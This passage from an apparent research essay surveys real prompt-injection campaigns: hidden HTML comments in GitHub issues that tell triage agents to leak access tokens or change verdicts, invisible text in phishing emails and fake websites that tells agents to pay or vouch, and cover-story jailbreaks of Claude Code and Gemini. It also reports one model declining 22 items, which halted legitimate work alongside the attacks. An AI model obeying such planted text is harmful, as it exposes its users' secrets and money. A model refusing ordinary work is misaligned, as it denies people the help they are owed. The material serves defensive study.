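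### Hidden comments on GitHub

GitHub is closer to the third-party injection setting. Anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project. The project's maintainers may read it, and so may an AI agent that sorts issues and has access to the project's passwords or keys. GitHub does not display HTML comments in an issue, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them.

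Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, collected about 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments, mostly from June to September 2026. About 4.9 million contained hidden text. They ran two rounds of classification with language models, checked for text copied from project templates, and did a manual review, which left 2,281 items with hidden text meant for an AI.

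On GitHub too, hidden text is mostly a convenient way to give software instructions. Only 43 of the 2,281 cases were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items collected. In 1,519 cases, projects were coordinating their own agents, for example by marking a task as taken. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, such as the language of a code review, and 345 were restrictions on agents or requests that they identify themselves.

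The attackers often prepared carefully. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 9 named that agent's own tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up. In one attack from July 2026, a maintainer of Google's Gemini CLI would have seen an ordinary crash report, but a hidden comment told the agent that checks for duplicates to copy the project's access token to a place from which it could leak. In total, 19 attacks tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for some other purpose (11 of these came from one account that wanted agents to promote its projects), and 8 tried to change the agent's verdict, for instance so that an issue would pass a security check.

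These attackers put their effort into learning how the agent worked. To hide the instruction, they only had to type a few characters around it.

Most of the hidden text also stayed online. When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still intact, and only one attacked project had removed the item. Some maintainers had closed the issue, which does not delete its text.

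They then replayed each attack on five models, using mock tools that had no real effect. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, carried out all or part of 8 attacks (19%), including four of the eight attacks meant to change a verdict. The other four models carried out none. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 items, which stopped both the attacks and the legitimate work.

The 19% is rough because with 43 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 33%, and the eleven near-copies from one account make the effective sample smaller. Each model also had only one turn, with prompts that approximated those of the real projects. But small models are a natural choice for an agent that has to read every new issue, so the model that failed may be the most realistic one in the test.

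The 43 authors may not all have been criminals. Six of the attacks would have sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that a flaw is real. Nakibly and Babo counted these attacks anyway, because the services can also receive real secrets.

### Phishing emails and fake websites

A phishing email usually has to get past a filter and deceive a person. The filter can read the email's code, while the person sees the displayed message.

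Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security reported in May 2026 that the trick they saw most often was padding phishing emails with harmless text so that an AI filter classifies them as ordinary mail. One email contained a sportswear advertisement in zero-size letters. Another contained a scene from a romance novel in pale blue on a slightly paler blue background. The three colour values of the text and background differed by 5, 3 and 2 levels out of 255. A picture of that text would therefore stay within 8/255 of a blank one, although the attacker had only picked two similar colours.

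The padding contains no instructions, though they call this indirect prompt injection. It is more like the tricks that got spam past filters in 2004. Explicit commands to a model make headlines but account for less than 1% of what they see.

Padding is common. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Barracuda, another email security company, identified more than a million phishing emails that used hidden text against AI filters. According to Cyber Daily, some of them used invisible text to break up phrases such as "Your password expired", so that a scanner looking for the exact wording would miss them.

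Attackers have also sent emails containing text written for a language model. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a phishing campaign whose messages included a passage that imitated browser data and an assistant's own reasoning, apparently to distract an AI scanner. They call the passage hidden, but a person could read its small dark grey letters. It came after a long blank space, evidently because the attacker expected recipients to stop scrolling before they reached it. The text's contrast with a white background is about 7.5, so it would have counted as visible under the web study's contrast test.

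*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a more elaborate case, which Sublime found on 22 October 2026. The emails contained fake invoices for around $88,000 and went mainly to financial controllers. Each also carried an instruction for any AI agent that read the mailbox. The attacker made the instruction white, one pixel high and confined to an area of zero size, and also wrote it in Unicode characters that have no visible shape. Either the formatting or the characters alone would probably have hidden it from the recipient. The characters may have been meant to evade filters that search for suspicious phrases.

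Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. In October 2026, Barracuda described a campaign in which one email targeted both the recipient and their AI assistant. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the visible message came with a password-protected attachment. If the recipient overlooked it, hidden text could make the assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. This attack depends on the recipient opening the email after reading the summary, so the visible part has to look like normal correspondence. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

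Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes two web campaigns that also targeted both people and agents. One fake website offered documentation for a programming library and claimed that users needed a $3 licence. It displayed the payment options openly, because human developers might pay too, and placed further payment instructions for agents in text positioned far off the screen and in data that search engines read. The other site imitated a cryptocurrency tracking service and used hidden text to instruct models to treat its address as the official one.

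Zscaler built an agent with no spending limit and let it visit the first site in a sandbox. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of 26 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The second site fooled one model when it saw the page alone, and a different model when it saw the page among other sources. It fooled none of them when they also had the genuine site for comparison.

No agent is confirmed to have paid a real attacker in the first campaign. The campaign's cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than those requested on the site. More generally, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reports a handful of attested victims of prompt injection as of May 2026. The low figures from Sublime and Darktrace are more believable because all these companies sell protection against such attacks and have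 some reason to publicise striking examples.

### What malicious users do

Researchers can't observe malicious users by surveying public pages, because these users usually jailbreak models in private conversations. The developer has the logs of these conversations and decides which cases to publish.

In the cases developers have described in detail, people mostly got past refusals with a cover story. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to break into organisations. They told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm, and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Google reported the same month that an attacker got Gemini to help, after it had first refused, by claiming to be in a hacking competition.

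Both inputs were disguised, but only to mislead the model about their purpose. They didn't have to look ordinary to a person when they were sent, though a cover story might delay an investigation if the developer later reviewed the conversation.

Stories are also common in collections of jailbreak prompts. Nakibly and Babo cite the best-known study of prompts shared online, *Do Anything Now* by Shen and colleagues. It is named after a popular prompt that asked ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions. Such prompts can be long and strange, and the people who share them don't seem to mind. But the study's collection contains only text, so it doesn't show how often people use altered pictures.

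Much of the misuse of Grok's image editing around January 2026 took place in public. Users of X replied to photographs of real people, most of them women, and asked Grok to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. Grok often complied, so many of these users needed only an ordinary photograph and an openly worded request. A hidden perturbation would not have helped them, although the people in the photographs might have wanted one to spoil the edits.

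None of these cases, whether by users or outsiders, is known to have involved an optimised perturbation. The outsiders often disguised their inputs with page styling, comments and special characters instead.

### What the surveys would have missed

The surveys provide no evidence that real attackers don't use perturbations. Khodayari and colleagues searched only text, so they would have found no perturbations even if these were common. Their study therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how often attackers use them.

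Reports of individual campaigns are slightly better evidence, because analysts start with a malicious message and try to explain all of it. But an analyst who finds a hidden instruction already has an explanation and may not examine the company logo in the same message. Even an analyst who did might not see a faint perturbation in it. A survey designed to find perturbations could run each picture through a process such as DiffPure, which removes most perturbations, and compare a model's descriptions of the picture before and after. This would be expensive, and the descriptions of some harmless pictures would also change.

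The surveys also can't show how often attackers hide text. On GitHub, Nakibly and Babo looked only for hidden text, so every attack they found was hidden. They had first searched a month of GitHub activity using a list of phrases like the one in the web study. After they made obvious exclusions, 116 of the 123 remaining matches were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection or quoting examples.

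The web study searched visible text too, but it probably missed more visible injections than hidden ones. Someone who expects nobody to read an instruction can use a crude stock phrase, while someone who puts it in plain view has a reason to word it like the rest of the page, for example as a recommendation or a notice. The study's list of phrases would be less likely to catch that wording. The 1.5% in the table is the visible share of crudely worded injections, and the visible share of all injections could be much higher.

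A fair estimate would need a sample chosen without regard to whether attacks are hidden or how they are worded, which is hard to get when attacks are so rare. If visible attacks on GitHub were as common as the hidden ones, someone would have to read about 3.3 million random items to find one. The web study could also miss injections because a site can show them only to particular agents and send everyone else, including the researchers' crawler, a clean page.

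### Cheap concealment and more valuable targets

Even without knowing these shares, it is clear that anyone who can edit a web page or file a bug report can hide an instruction, and that people who had studied their target closely used the simplest kind of concealment. This choice makes sense because a hidden comment gives the agent the attacker's exact words, whereas hidden perturbations in the transfer tests made commercial models take an exact action at most 10% of the time. The instruction can also be as long and blunt as the attacker likes, as in the laboratory demonstrations with undrawn text.

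Attackers could change their methods if defenders block the easy ones. When Nakibly and Babo removed HTML comments before the models saw the items, no model carried out any of the attacks. They found one platform that already does this for its agent. Removing all comments also breaks the projects' own uses of them, so they recommend removing only those that outsiders write. An agent that works from screenshots wouldn't receive comments or headers. An outsider attacking it would have to use visible text, very faint text or a perturbation, and research on how small a change can be would matter more than it does now.

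Attackers may also accept higher costs as agents handle more money. Suppose a perturbation costs $2,000 to prepare for each target and works 5% of the time. The expected return is 15 cents from a $3 licence fee and $4,400 from an $88,000 invoice, so only the invoice would justify the cost. But if a hidden comment works equally often and costs nothing, the attacker will use that instead. A valuable target makes perturbations worth paying for only where cheaper methods have stopped working or work less well.

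There is little sign of such a shift so far. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025. On GitHub, however, there were 15 new attacks in June (11 of them from one account), 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. Bertiger and Wescott expect attacks on agents that manage mailboxes to remain rare until such agents are common.

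People may also be more involved when agents handle more valuable tasks. Mascellino reports that Barracuda recommends having a person approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. An attacker who has taken over the agent would then still have to get an invoice past that person. If the approver compares the bank details with an earlier invoice from the same supplier, they could spot the fraud even if the attacker's changes to the pixels are imperceptible.
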